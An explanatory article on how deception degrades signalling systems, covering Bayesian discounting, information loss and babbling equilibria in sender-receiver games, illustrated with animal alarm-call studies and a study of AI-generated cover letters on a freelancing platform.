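# How Deception Erodes a Signalling System: Discounting, Lost Credibility and Babbling

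## Senders, receivers and signals that carry information

A signalling system links a sender, who observes some state of the world and emits a signal, to a receiver, who acts on that signal. Examples of signals include monkeys' alarm calls, manufacturers' warranties, framed diplomas and the flashes of fireflies looking for mates. Economists, biologists and philosophers all study such systems, largely with the same mathematical model, and all have to account for senders who deceive. Once receivers learn that a signal is sometimes false, they tend to give it less weight, whoever sends it. This response, usually called discounting, means that honest senders' signals also convey less than before. In the extreme case, which game theorists call babbling, signals bear no relation to the state and receivers ignore them.

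### The sender-receiver game

*Signaling Games*, a 2007 survey by the economist Joel Sobel, sets out the general form of the model. Chance picks a state *t*, with probabilities that both players know in advance. The sender sees the state and chooses a signal *s*. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an action *a*. Each player then receives a payoff, a number that may depend on the state, the signal and the action. The sender's strategy is a rule that maps states to signals, and the receiver's is a rule that maps signals to actions. Either rule may involve chance. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

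The sender and receiver each have their own payoffs, and how well they can communicate depends on how closely those payoffs agree. The philosopher David Lewis began in 1969 with full agreement. In his game, as *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes it, both players receive the same payoff, and each state has exactly one correct action. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019) gives the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. If she says "rain", he brings an umbrella, and both are better off when he gets it right. Lewis reserved the term "signalling system" for an equilibrium in which the action always fits the state. The words are arbitrary. If husband and wife both swapped "rain" and "dry", they would do just as well, which is why Lewis could treat meaning as a convention.

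A payoff table from *Communication and Representation* (2020) shows how much a signal can be worth. It has three states and three actions. The first action gives each player 5 in the first state and nothing in the others, and the third action gives each player 5 in the third state and nothing in the others. The second action is safer, giving each player 2 in the second state and 1 in the others. If the states are equally likely, a receiver without a signal can average at most 5/3, while one who follows a perfect signal averages 4. The sender and receiver always get the same payoff in this table, but the model does not require that. For example, a street vendor who says a watch is a genuine Rolex profits from selling it even if it is fake, while the buyer benefits only if it is genuine.

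### How a signal changes probabilities

Before seeing a signal, the receiver gives each state some probability, the prior. The probability after seeing the signal, which may differ, is the posterior. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it moves these probabilities. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains that a signal moves a state's probability only in the sense that the probability given the signal differs from the probability without it. The difference comes from the sender's habits, including any faults in the sender's eyesight or delivery.

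Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that the wife looks out through a dirty window, so that her report is right three times in four whatever the weather. When she says "rain", the probability of rain goes from 1/2 to 3/4 and the probability of dry weather from 1/2 to 1/4. To turn this shift into a quantity, take the posterior of each state, multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of posterior over prior, and add the results:

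3/4 × log₂(3/4 ÷ 1/2) + 1/4 × log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/2) ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits.

One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The word "dry" yields 0.19 bits as well, by symmetry. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all the signals, with each signal weighted by how often the sender uses it:

I = Σₛ P(s) Σₜ P(t | s) log₂ [P(t | s) ÷ P(t)].

The information conveyed here is again 0.19 bits. A wife with a clean window, who was always right, would convey the full 1 bit. One who was right nine times in ten would convey 0.53 bits, and one who was right half the time would convey nothing. Information therefore drops much faster than accuracy. A report that is right three-quarters of the time carries less than a fifth of the information in a perfect one.

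Mutual information measures the link between states and signals, not what anyone does with the signals. Skyrms gives the example of a receiver who reads every signal backwards and always takes the wrong action. The signals are as informative as they could be, but both players get nothing. A signal can likewise remain informative while receivers ignore it. Lachmann (2013), in *The value of information in signals and cues*, applies the measure to animal behaviour partly because it avoids the question of how a signalling system evolves.

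### Deception without intent

In ordinary speech, a deceiver intends to plant a false belief. Intentions and beliefs are hard to measure in animals, so biologists often use a functional definition. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) say that deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. Because the signaller must benefit, a bird that mistakes a pigeon for a hawk and gives the alarm is mistaken rather than deceptive if it gains nothing from the other birds' reaction. In a signalling game, a signal is deceptive if the sender emits it in a state it does not normally indicate, and it moves the receiver's belief away from the truth to the sender's benefit.

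False alarm calls over food are a well-documented case. Capuchin monkeys have a call, the hiccup, for predators on the ground, and two or more hiccups in quick succession mark urgent danger. In experiments that Skyrms and Barrett summarise, the primatologist Brandon Wheeler put pieces of banana on feeding platforms and recorded the calls as a group of monkeys arrived. Low-ranking monkeys gave urgent alarms when there was no predator, almost always when a dominant animal stood between them and the food. Nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40 per cent of the time. When they did, the caller got more food in about 70 per cent of cases, so just over a quarter of the false calls gained the caller food. To tell whether the monkeys that stayed put doubted the calls, we would need to know how often the same animals flee from genuine ones.

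Definitions of functional deception differ in their details. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) argues that the phrase "appropriate if Y means X" is too loose. Running away would also be appropriate if an alarm call meant that poachers were coming, but no one thinks a call is deceptive merely because there are no poachers. Skyrms starts from misinformation, which a signal conveys when it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. He counts this as deception only if the sender does it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Birch notes that without these conditions, any honest but ambiguous signal would count as deceptive.

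It is also harder to say whether a signal is deceptive when receivers already expect deceivers. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay, illustrates this with fireflies. A firefly enters a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. At first only mates flash, so a flash always means a mate. Then predators begin to imitate the flash. Once the prey species has adjusted, a flash implies a probability of 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. A firefly that sees a predator's flash now correctly raises its estimate of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, so it is unclear whether the flash is still deceptive. But the flash also doubles the probability of a mate where there is none, which is enough for misinformation in Skyrms's sense. Skyrms and Barrett would reach the same verdict for a different reason. They take a signal's meaning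 from the contexts in which sender and receiver share an interest, so the flash still means "ready to mate" however many predators use it. The difficulty disappears when there are only two states, because whatever raises the probability of the false state lowers that of the true one by the same amount.

### Why receivers attend at all

If natural selection shapes receivers for their own benefit, they should attend to a signal only when doing so helps them on average. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if it holds enough information, often enough, that the receiver does better by assessing it than by ignoring it. But when receivers attend to a signal, senders can gain by faking it. Suppose that animals in a contest honestly display how far they are willing to fight, and that the less willing one gives way. A cheat that always gives the fiercest display will win many contests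 without fighting, so cheating will spread. When cheats are common enough, receivers should evolve to ignore the display, yet threat displays are very common in nature.

In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs criticised the older view of animal communication as a cooperative exchange of information. They proposed that a signaller manipulates the receiver for its own ends, and that any information it shares is likely to be false. Searcy and Nowicki accept this criticism but see a problem with the alternative. If signals on average contain nothing of use to receivers, receivers should stop responding. Signallers would then gain nothing by signalling, and the system should disappear.

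Krebs and Dawkins gave the receiver a larger role in a 1984 chapter, which Noble (1999) summarises and tests in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. They argued that communication starts with what they call mind-reading. A dog notices that bared teeth tend to come before an attack, and it runs. That gives the other dog a reason to bare its teeth even when it lacks the strength or inclination to fight, which is manipulation. Receivers then evolve resistance, and manipulators evolve stronger signals to overcome it, such as adding a growl and bristling hair to the bared teeth. This is an arms race in the sense of Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species*, in which an adaptation on one side prompts a counter-adaptation on the other, and the exchange may escalate without settling. Where the two parties have a common interest, Krebs and Dawkins expected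 signals to shrink to what they called conspiratorial whispers, because receivers are eager to be persuaded.

Noble found only part of this in his models. He let signallers inform receivers about a hidden state that was either high or low, and he let receivers opt out by giving the same response to everything. Signalling evolved only where it benefited both parties. Where it did evolve, signallers used the cheapest signals available, and costly arms races never began. In a richer simulation, where signal strength varied continuously, signals did become cheaper as the parties' interests converged, which fits the whispers. Noble takes his results to support a modified version of the original argument. His models best support the part about receivers being able to opt out, which limits how much deception a system can sustain. Searcy and Nowicki (2019) describe the same limit in *Signal reliability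 and intraspecific deception*, arguing that signals at evolutionary equilibrium should be reliable enough for receivers to benefit from responding. They allow one exception, for signals that exploit an existing bias in the receiver's senses.

### Cheap talk and babbling

A peacock's train is a burden to grow and carry, and theorists have argued that the right kind of burden can keep a signal honest. Cheap talk, by contrast, consists of messages that place no burden on the sender and that nobody can verify. In Sobel's notation, both players' payoffs depend on the state and the action, but not directly on the message.

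Every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium has a babbling one. Suppose the receiver believes that messages are unrelated to the state. Then no message shifts the receiver's prior, and the receiver always takes the action that was best before any message arrived. Since messages are free and all lead to the same action, they all give the sender the same payoff, and the sender may as well pick them at random. If the sender does that, the receiver is right to think the messages meaningless, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

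Babbling can occur without a conflict of interest. The husband and wife with their umbrella could be stuck in it too, if she chose her words at random and he had stopped listening. Better equilibria may exist alongside the babbling one. In a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender would like an action slightly higher than the one that suits the receiver. Suppose that all states are equally likely, that the gap is 1/20, and that each player's loss is the square of the distance from his or her own ideal. Then an equilibrium can contain up to three messages, which amount to "below 2/15", "between 2/15 and 7/15" and "above 7/15". There is also an equilibrium with two messages and one with a single message, which is babbling. Both players expect to do better with three messages than with one, but neither can bring about the change alone.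 Whether play falls into babbling depends on how senders and receivers adjust to each other over time, which the definition of an equilibrium does not describe.

Conflict of interest affects whether communication can do better than babbling. In Sobel's example, job applicants can simply announce their ability. Every applicant prefers a higher wage, so all of them would make whichever announcement brought it, and employers would learn nothing. For cheap talk to inform, senders in different states must want different things from the receiver, or some senders must tell the truth regardless of their interests.

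### Honest senders and a share *d* who always say "good"

The simplest mixture of honest and deceptive senders needs only two states. The state is good or bad, with probability 1/2 each, and the sender says "good" or "bad" at no cost. A share 1 − *d* of senders report the state truthfully. The remaining share *d* say "good" whatever the state, because they gain when receivers believe it. A sender's kind has no bearing on which state occurs. This gives four cases:

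| State | Sender | Message | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Honest | "good" | (1 − *d*)/2 |
| Good | Always says "good" | "good" | *d*/2 |
| Bad | Honest | "bad" | (1 − *d*)/2 |
| Bad | Always says "good" | "good" | *d*/2 |

Sobel calls both kinds of sender behavioural types, players who follow a fixed strategy instead of choosing the best one. The receiver hears the message without knowing which kind of sender it came from, then decides whether to act as if the state were good. The message is deceptive only when a sender who always says "good" sends it in a bad state, since the same message is true when the state is good.

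## How receivers learn to discount an unreliable signal

A receiver who knows that some senders say "good" whatever the state can work out how far to believe the word. In the running example, a true "good" has probability 1/2 and a false one has probability *d*/2. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the probability of a true "good" by the probability of any "good":

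P(good | "good") = 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + *d*/2) = 1/(1 + *d*).

Out of every 100 messages, a receiver would on average hear the following:

| *d* | "Good" messages | False "good" messages | P(good given "good") | "Bad" messages | P(bad given "bad") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5 | 0.91 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 10 | 0.83 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 0.67 | 25 | 1.00 |

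When *d* is 0.2, one "good" in six is false, rather than one in five, because the deceivers happen to be right half the time. Each further deceiver lowers the receiver's belief in "good" by less than the one before. Raising the share of deceivers from none to 10 per cent lowers that belief by 9 points, while raising it from 40 to 50 per cent lowers it by about 5, to 0.67. Even if every sender were a deceiver, "good" would leave the probability at the prior of 1/2. Whether 0.67 is high enough to act on depends on what the receiver stands to gain or lose.

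Receivers still fully believe "bad", since only honest senders ever say it. They discount only the signal that deceivers imitate. For the same reason, a street vendor who admits that a watch is a fake is easy to believe, no matter how many other vendors lie.

Receivers discount a signal more when the state that deceivers falsely report is rare. If the prior probability of a good state is *p* instead of 1/2, the posterior becomes *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If *d* is 0.1 and one state in ten is good, hearing "good" raises the probability of a good state only to 0.53. The same applies to alarm calls about rare predators, because even a few false callers can account for a large share of the alarms.

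### Estimating *d* from experience

Receivers seldom know *d* in advance, but they can estimate it by counting how many past messages turned out true or false. Suppose that 60 out of 100 messages were "good", and that 50 of those turned out true and 10 false. The share that was true, 50/60 or 0.83, is the posterior, so the receiver doesn't need a theory of who is deceiving whom. Dividing the false messages by the true ones gives *d*, 10/50 = 0.2, because the two occur in the ratio *d*/2 to 1/2. Small counts can mislead receivers. When *d* is 0.2, about a third of receivers who have heard only six "good" messages will have heard no false ones, and they may conclude that every sender is honest.

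A receiver can count false messages only if it finds out what was true. If 60 messages in 100 say "good", *d* could be 0.2 with half the states good, or everyone could be honest with 60 per cent of the states good. A receiver who knows from some other source how often good states occur can infer *d* from the surplus of good news. Acting on a signal can also cut off the feedback. A monkey that flees at every alarm may never learn which alarms were false, and a person who accepts an AI system's confident answer without checking it never learns whether it was right.

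Some animals learn from this kind of feedback. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* describes a playback experiment in which Western Australian magpies heard a series of alarm calls, either with a snake as evidence of danger or without one. The birds reacted alike to the first call in either series. By the eighth, they spent less time on the lookout if there had been no snake, and the difference remained when the researchers tested their recall soon afterwards. Both series repeated the call, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference.

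A count of true and false alarms leaves out the predators that no animal calls at. *Multiple adaptive and non-adaptive processes determine responsiveness to heterospecific alarm calls*, a study of African savannah herbivores, therefore separates the reliability of a single call from the consistency of a caller, meaning how dependably it calls when the listener's predators are present. To measure how informative the calls were, the researchers ran 649 trials in which they showed herds life-sized photographs of five predators, with a reedbuck as a control, and recorded any alarm calls over the next five minutes. In the running example, "good" becomes less reliable as *d* grows, but every sender still says it in every good state. "Bad" remains perfectly reliable, but senders fail to say it in a share *d* of bad states.

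### Discounting a sender or a kind of signal

The formula 1/(1 + *d*) applies to a receiver who cannot tell senders apart. Such a receiver discounts every signal of that kind, so honest senders lose credibility along with deceivers. A receiver who recognises individuals can keep a separate record for each. In the running example, honest senders never make mistakes, so a single false "good" proves that its sender is a deceiver. From then on, that sender's "good" should leave the receiver's belief at 1/2, while the other senders keep their credibility.

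However, a receiver can't learn which kind of sender it is dealing with from a true "good", because both kinds say "good" in a good state. A deceiver who has seen only good states has therefore never sent a false message. The two kinds send different messages only in bad states, and the chance that no bad state has come up in five messages from one sender is 1 in 32.

Outside the example, honest senders also make mistakes, so one false alarm is weaker evidence of deception and the receiver needs a longer record. To build one, it must recognise each sender, remember what that sender did, and meet it often enough to judge its reliability. Where this is too demanding, receivers can instead track the reliability of broader categories, such as neighbours, low-ranking animals, or any call heard near food.

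Receivers can even group callers by species. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) reviews evidence that less vulnerable species tend to take less notice of the alarm calls of more vulnerable ones. The more vulnerable species call at animals that pose little threat to the listener, so many of their calls are false alarms to it. Hornbills distinguish between different alarms from the same monkeys. They respond to the alarm for crowned eagles, which also hunt hornbills, but not to the alarm for leopards, which rarely do. None of these callers is deceiving anyone. An animal can discount an honest signal that is often irrelevant to it, so a weak response does not by itself show that the listener has detected deceit.

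### Vervet monkeys and ground squirrels

In playbacks first published in 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth tested whether vervet monkeys compare calls by their meaning. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes how they repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to a listener when no leopard was near. The listener soon stopped responding, but when they played the same monkey's eagle alarm, she reacted as strongly as if a monkey had seen an eagle.

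Vervet monkeys often give a long trill, the "wrr", when they meet a neighbouring group, and a different-sounding call, the "chutter", in more aggressive encounters. A listener that had stopped responding to one monkey's wrr also responded weakly to that monkey's chutter. Open University's *Vocal communication*, a teaching text, adds that listeners responded at once when the researchers switched to a different monkey's chutter. The vervets therefore discounted a particular caller on a particular subject, even when that caller used a different sound with a similar meaning.

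It is less clear that the vervets had learned that the caller was unreliable. Animals often respond less to any call they hear repeatedly, whether or not it is accurate. Repeating a wrr should not by itself weaken the response to a chutter, which supports the learning account. But the 1996 description mentions no listeners who heard the call equally often with a rival group in view, a comparison that would separate the effect of false calls from that of repetition. It also does not give the number of animals.

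James Hare and Brent Atkins came closer to testing reputation in their 2001 study of Richardson's ground squirrels, because they compared callers with different records instead of wearing out the response to one caller. These squirrels give an alarm call when they spot a badger or a coyote. Milius reports in *When ground squirrels cry badger* that Hare had discovered by accident that tossing his hat towards a youngster set off the call, which gave the researchers a way to collect recordings. The squirrels paid less attention to a neighbour whose calls they associated with false alarms than to a source with a better record.

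### Siberian jays

Siberian jays distrust some callers that have never deceived them. They live in small groups, each with its own territory, and survive the winter on food they hid there in autumn. Intruding neighbours sometimes give the warning call for a perched hawk when there is no hawk, which can get them access to food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recordings of this call to breeding jays in northern Sweden while each bird was feeding alone on pig fat.

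In one experiment, 12 breeders each heard calls from a former group member they had lived with two to five years earlier and from a stranger from at least 6 km away. A second experiment used 28 pairs of breeders from adjacent territories and compared the calls of neighbours with those of strangers. The researchers timed how long the birds took to leave the food and then to return.

| Experiment | Caller | Average time to leave (seconds) | Average time to return (seconds) |
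|---|---|---|---|
| Former group members | Former group member | 0.3 | 437 |
| Former group members | Stranger | 9.2 | 184 |
| Neighbours | Neighbour | 20.1 | 193 |
| Neighbours | Stranger | 15.2 | 132 |
| No playback | None | 45.1 | 68 |

The small differences in how the jays responded to calls from neighbours and strangers were within the range of chance. Jays meet their neighbours about once a day, so familiarity alone does not make them believe a caller. They also cannot have been relying only on their own experience of being deceived, because they had never met the strangers. They seem to distinguish birds they have shared a group with from all others. Among former group members, neither kinship nor the length of time together made a difference. This distinction makes sense because group members depend on the same food stores and have little to gain by frightening each other away from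 them.

A jay that sorts callers by relationship also avoids a long wait for evidence. Cunha and Griesser observed a false hawk call about every fifth day and a perched hawk about once in 8.5 months, or roughly 50 false calls for every hawk. A bird that kept a separate count for each neighbour might wait years for one of them to give a true alarm. Breeders still gave strangers' calls some weight, leaving sooner after one than they did with no call, although the researchers recorded the no-call baseline in a later year.

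The experiment cannot show how a jay decides whom to believe. The jay might remember individual voices or respond to calls that sound like its own, since former group members' calls were more alike than those of neighbours or strangers. The experiment also cannot show whether trust comes from a bird's own experience or from watching others. In an earlier playback study, breeders feeding with young birds fled at once from the calls of unknown breeders. Cunha and Griesser suggest that the young learn what the call means by watching older birds respond. If so, a breeder may flee from a call that it would ignore if it were alone, which makes it harder to treat fleeing as evidence of belief.

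### Capuchins and the effect of context

Brandon Wheeler found that capuchin monkeys ignored 70.5 per cent of hiccup alarms given during competition at banana platforms, and were more likely to respond to calls given outside such competition. Either the monkeys could hear that the false alarms were different, or the situation affected how they responded. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt later tested these explanations with wild tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (2012).

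The researchers first looked for differences in sound between genuine and false alarms. They recorded 163 bouts of calling: 60 in response to predators (mostly models), 54 after aggression from other monkeys, and 49 with no apparent cause. Using 28 measurements of each call, a statistical classifier assigned 44 per cent of calls to the right context under cross-validation, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Once the analysis allowed for differences between individual callers, accuracy fell to 37 per cent, no better than guessing. The researchers then played calls from a hidden speaker to monkeys that were not competing for food. Ten of 12 monkeys reacted to genuine alarms, and 11 of 12 to false ones. Seven fled from the false alarms and only two from the genuine ones. If the monkeys could tell the calls apart by sound, one would expect the opposite, but with so few trials the difference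 may be chance. According to the paper's discussion, listeners ignored 16.7 per cent of the false alarms, but 11 reactions in 12 gives 8.3 per cent.

Detectable differences in sound therefore seem a poor explanation for what happens at the platforms, and distrust of particular callers does not explain it well either. All the recorded false alarms came from monkeys known to give them, 10 of the 12 from low-ranking animals, and listeners away from the food still reacted. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt conclude that context is the best explanation, though they allow that monkeys may distrust subordinates only around food. During competition at the platforms, a hiccup is more likely to be deceptive than to mark a predator, so a monkey that tracked how often hiccups were false in that context would have good reason to doubt the call.

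But context could also change a monkey's behaviour without changing its beliefs. A monkey may take the hiccup as seriously as ever but stay because it would lose the bananas by leaving. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt call this behaviour "counterdistractive" rather than counterdeceptive. Wheeler's earlier observations fit either account. Monkeys at the platforms fled less often than elsewhere but were about as likely to look around, which takes little effort and gives the caller no chance to take the food. The researchers suggest testing the capuchins' separate alarm for birds of prey, which they do not use deceptively. If monkeys at the platforms ignored that call too, the cause would be the food rather than a history of false hiccups.

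Context also makes the vervet evidence harder to interpret. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) re-analysed vervet calls and could readily tell apart the calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but noted that vervets give similar-sounding calls in aggressive encounters. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, the barks that males gave at ground predators and at rival groups were also acoustically very similar. A vervet that ignores a bark during a confrontation may have correctly taken it to be about the rivals.

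### Golden snub-nosed monkeys

Golden snub-nosed monkeys seem to have good reason to discount alarms at feeding time. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a free-ranging band in China's Qinling Mountains that people supply with food. They analysed 7,772 alarm calls across 200 feeding bouts, of which 3,494 were answers to other alarms. They attributed 221 of the remaining calls to possible threats and 142 to aggression, and classed the other 3,915 as deceptive. Excluding the answers, only about one alarm in 20 marked a possible threat.

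Females gave deceptive calls more often than males, but the monkeys did not clearly discount females' calls more. The caller's age and sex, its position, and the rank of its breeding unit did not predict whether others fled, nor did they reliably predict whether others responded at all, though the effect of age and sex narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Unlike the capuchins, the monkeys responded most when deceptive calls were also most frequent, which was in winter, in bad weather and at the start of feeding. Responses included calling back as well as fleeing, so some may have been further attempts to scare rivals away from the food.

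Flight, by contrast, became more likely the longer it had been since the previous deceptive call, and nothing else the researchers measured had a clear effect. The monkeys may have remembered false alarms only briefly, or they may merely have grown used to a repeated sound. Wang and colleagues did not play recordings to the monkeys, so they could not tell which explanation was right. They also acknowledge that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress under competition. If so, many of the 3,915 calls were not false alarms, and the monkeys had much less deception to discount.

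## What honest senders lose when receivers discount

Discounting protects receivers from false signals, but it also limits how much an honest sender can change their beliefs. The limit is easiest to see in odds, the probability of a good state divided by the probability of a bad one. By Bayes's rule, a message multiplies the receiver's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often senders give that message in a good state than in a bad one. In the running example, every sender says "good" in a good state, but only the deceivers, a share *d*, say it in a bad state, so the ratio is 1/*d*. Hearing "good" multiplies the odds by ten if *d* is 0.1, but only by five if *d* is 0.2.

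### A ceiling on the evidence

However certain an honest sender is, "good" cannot multiply the receiver's odds of the good state by more than 1/*d*. Suppose honest senders are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever state occurs. If everyone were honest, "good" would multiply the odds by 99. If a tenth of senders deceive, it multiplies them by only 9.1, because in a bad state the receiver hears "good" from deceivers 10 per cent of the time and from mistaken honest senders a further 0.9 per cent. If the honest senders cut their errors to one in a thousand, the multiplier rises only to 9.9.

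Repeating the message does not help either, since a deceiver would repeat it too, but agreement between separate senders does. If a receiver picks two senders at random, the chance that both are deceivers is *d*², so two messages of "good" can multiply the odds that the message is true by 100 when *d* is 0.1. This assumes that one deceiver cannot pose as several senders.

The same ratio applies when nobody is deceiving anyone. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* measures the strength of a fingerprint examiner's identification as the rate of true identifications divided by the rate of false ones. The ratio is about 500 at the threshold the paper estimates for a group of examiners. It would fall to 38.7 if they relaxed their threshold until they identified 88 per cent of matching pairs and 2.2 per cent of non-matching pairs as matches. Even an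 examiner who identified every matching pair could not exceed about 45 at that false identification rate.

The ceiling matters most to honest senders with surprising news. Suppose a receiver puts the odds of a good state at 1 to 1,000, and only one sender in a hundred is a deceiver. A true "good" raises the odds to 1 to 10, so the receiver should still think the message is probably false. In the running example, a single message can raise the odds above even only if the prior odds are greater than *d*. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a similar argument in his book *Probability Theory* about Mrs Stewart, a supposed telepath. He argued that if deception was more probable than telepathy to begin with, then the more astonishing her reported results were, the more strongly they pointed to deception.

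### How much information is left

The ceiling applies to one message. Mutual information averages over both messages, and the table shows how it falls as deceivers become more common. The last column gives the mutual information for receivers who could recognise deceivers and ignore them.

| *d* | Most that "good" can multiply the odds | Bits in "good" | Bits in "bad" | Mutual information (bits) | If receivers could recognise deceivers (bits) |
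|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never sent | 0 | 0 |

Take the row where *d* is 0.2. The receiver hears "good" with probability 0.6 and "bad" with probability 0.4. After "good", the probability of a good state is 5/6 and that of a bad state 1/6, and both were 1/2 before. The message therefore carries

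5/6 × log₂(5/6 ÷ 1/2) + 1/6 × log₂(1/6 ÷ 1/2) ≈ 0.61 − 0.26 = 0.35 bits.

After "bad", the receiver is certain, so that message carries 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. The average across the two messages is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.61 bits.

The first deceivers remove the most information. If a tenth of senders deceive, the signal loses 0.24 bits, about a quarter of its information, and the next tenth removes another 0.15. One deceiver in a hundred removes 0.04 bits, whereas adding one more in a hundred when half the senders already deceive removes less than 0.01. When everyone is honest, receivers can be certain that "good" is true. A few deceivers put every "good" in doubt, and later ones only add to that doubt.

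Part of the loss is unavoidable, because deceivers convey nothing. If *d* is 0.2 and receivers could recognise deceivers, they would get a full bit from each honest sender, an average of 0.8 bits per sender. They actually get 0.61, and the other 0.19 bits are lost because receivers cannot tell honest senders from deceivers. This further loss affects only honest senders with good news, since receivers still fully believe "bad".

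One-sided errors destroy less information than equally frequent errors in both directions. When *d* is 0.2, nine messages in ten are true, and each message carries 0.61 bits on average. A wife's equally accurate weather reports carry only 0.53 bits, because she can be wrong about both rain and dry weather.

### Distortion that a receiver can undo

False signals can still carry information if different states produce different signals. If every sender said "good" in bad states and "bad" in good ones, a receiver who knew this could reverse each message and learn the true state.

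Suppose that referees grade job candidates from 1 to 5 and that each grade is equally common. An honest grade carries log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If every referee adds one point, and the form has room for a 6, employers can subtract the point and lose no information. An employer who doesn't know about the inflation will overrate every candidate, but the grades still carry the same information, and the employer can learn from experience how to read them.

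If the form stops at 5, candidates who deserve a 4 and candidates who deserve a 5 both get a 5. Employers cannot tell them apart, and the grades carry 1.92 bits. Employers also lose information if the form has room for a 6 but only half the referees inflate, and employers cannot tell which half. A grade of 4 may then mean a true 4 or an inflated 3, and the grades carry only 1.52 bits. Employers lose this information even if they know exactly how many referees inflate and by how much.

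*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a more general version of the mixed case. Its senders differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can push their action higher, called their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about how senders would naturally act.

The deceivers in the running example also cause the kind of distortion that receivers cannot undo, because "good" now comes from both states. A receiver who knows *d* exactly can work out how much to believe "good", but not which messages are false. The information is already lost when the message arrives, so discounting does not destroy it, and a receiver who refused to discount would only be wrong more often.

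### Cover letters after the AI Bid Writer

Freelancer.com offers some evidence of how this loss spreads to other senders. Employers there post short jobs, and freelancers bid with a price and a short cover letter. The economist Anaïs Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they value any information beyond the price. In April 2023 the platform gave members on its more expensive plans the AI Bid Writer, a button that generates a letter to match the job post. Employers could not see who had used it.

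Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in PHP programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured a letter's tailoring by how much of the job post's distinctive vocabulary it shared. Before the launch, bids with letters one standard deviation more tailored were 17 per cent more likely to win the job.

Cui and colleagues compared the letters of workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any change that affects both groups equally. They estimate that access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations and that using the tool raised it by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most, which narrowed the differences employers had relied on.

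OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general-purpose model that can also write cover letters, five weeks earlier, which complicates the comparison. Cui and colleagues assume that its effect on the two groups had settled within a month. Their estimate for tailoring holds under moderate departures from the assumption that the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, but their estimate that access raised callbacks by 5.2 per cent does not. They count a callback when the employer opens a private conversation with the bidder.

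Their best-known result is that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent after the launch. This estimate also comes from observed behaviour, but the comparison is weaker, because it sets all bids before the launch against all bids after it, with no control group. GPT-4 or anything else that changed that spring could have contributed to the fall. One standard deviation of extra tailoring went with a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher before the launch and about 0.24 points higher afterwards. The correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Even before the launch, tailoring accounted for less than 0.03 per cent of the variation in callbacks, and that share fell by nearly two-thirds.

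Workers who did not use the tool also lost. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 69.8 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 35.8 per cent for letters written without it. Employers could not see which letters came from the tool, so a fall in both groups is what one would expect if they discounted tailored letters in general. But some workers who did not use the tool may have used ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe, so the 35.8 per cent cannot be read purely as a loss to people who wrote their own letters. The larger fall for letters from the tool also suggests that employers could recognise some of them.

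Employers reacted within the first month. Over the following months, the link fell by 51.0 per cent among employers who had hired on the platform before and by 28.5 per cent among those who had not. Few employers on the platform hire often enough to learn by counting good and bad hires. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may instead have inferred the change from news about AI or from an unusual number of polished letters, and that experienced employers had a basis for comparison.

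### Turning to work histories

Employers who trusted letters less gave more weight to workers' records. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, became 22 per cent stronger after the launch. This too is a before-and-after estimate, and the corresponding change for job offers was small and statistically insignificant.

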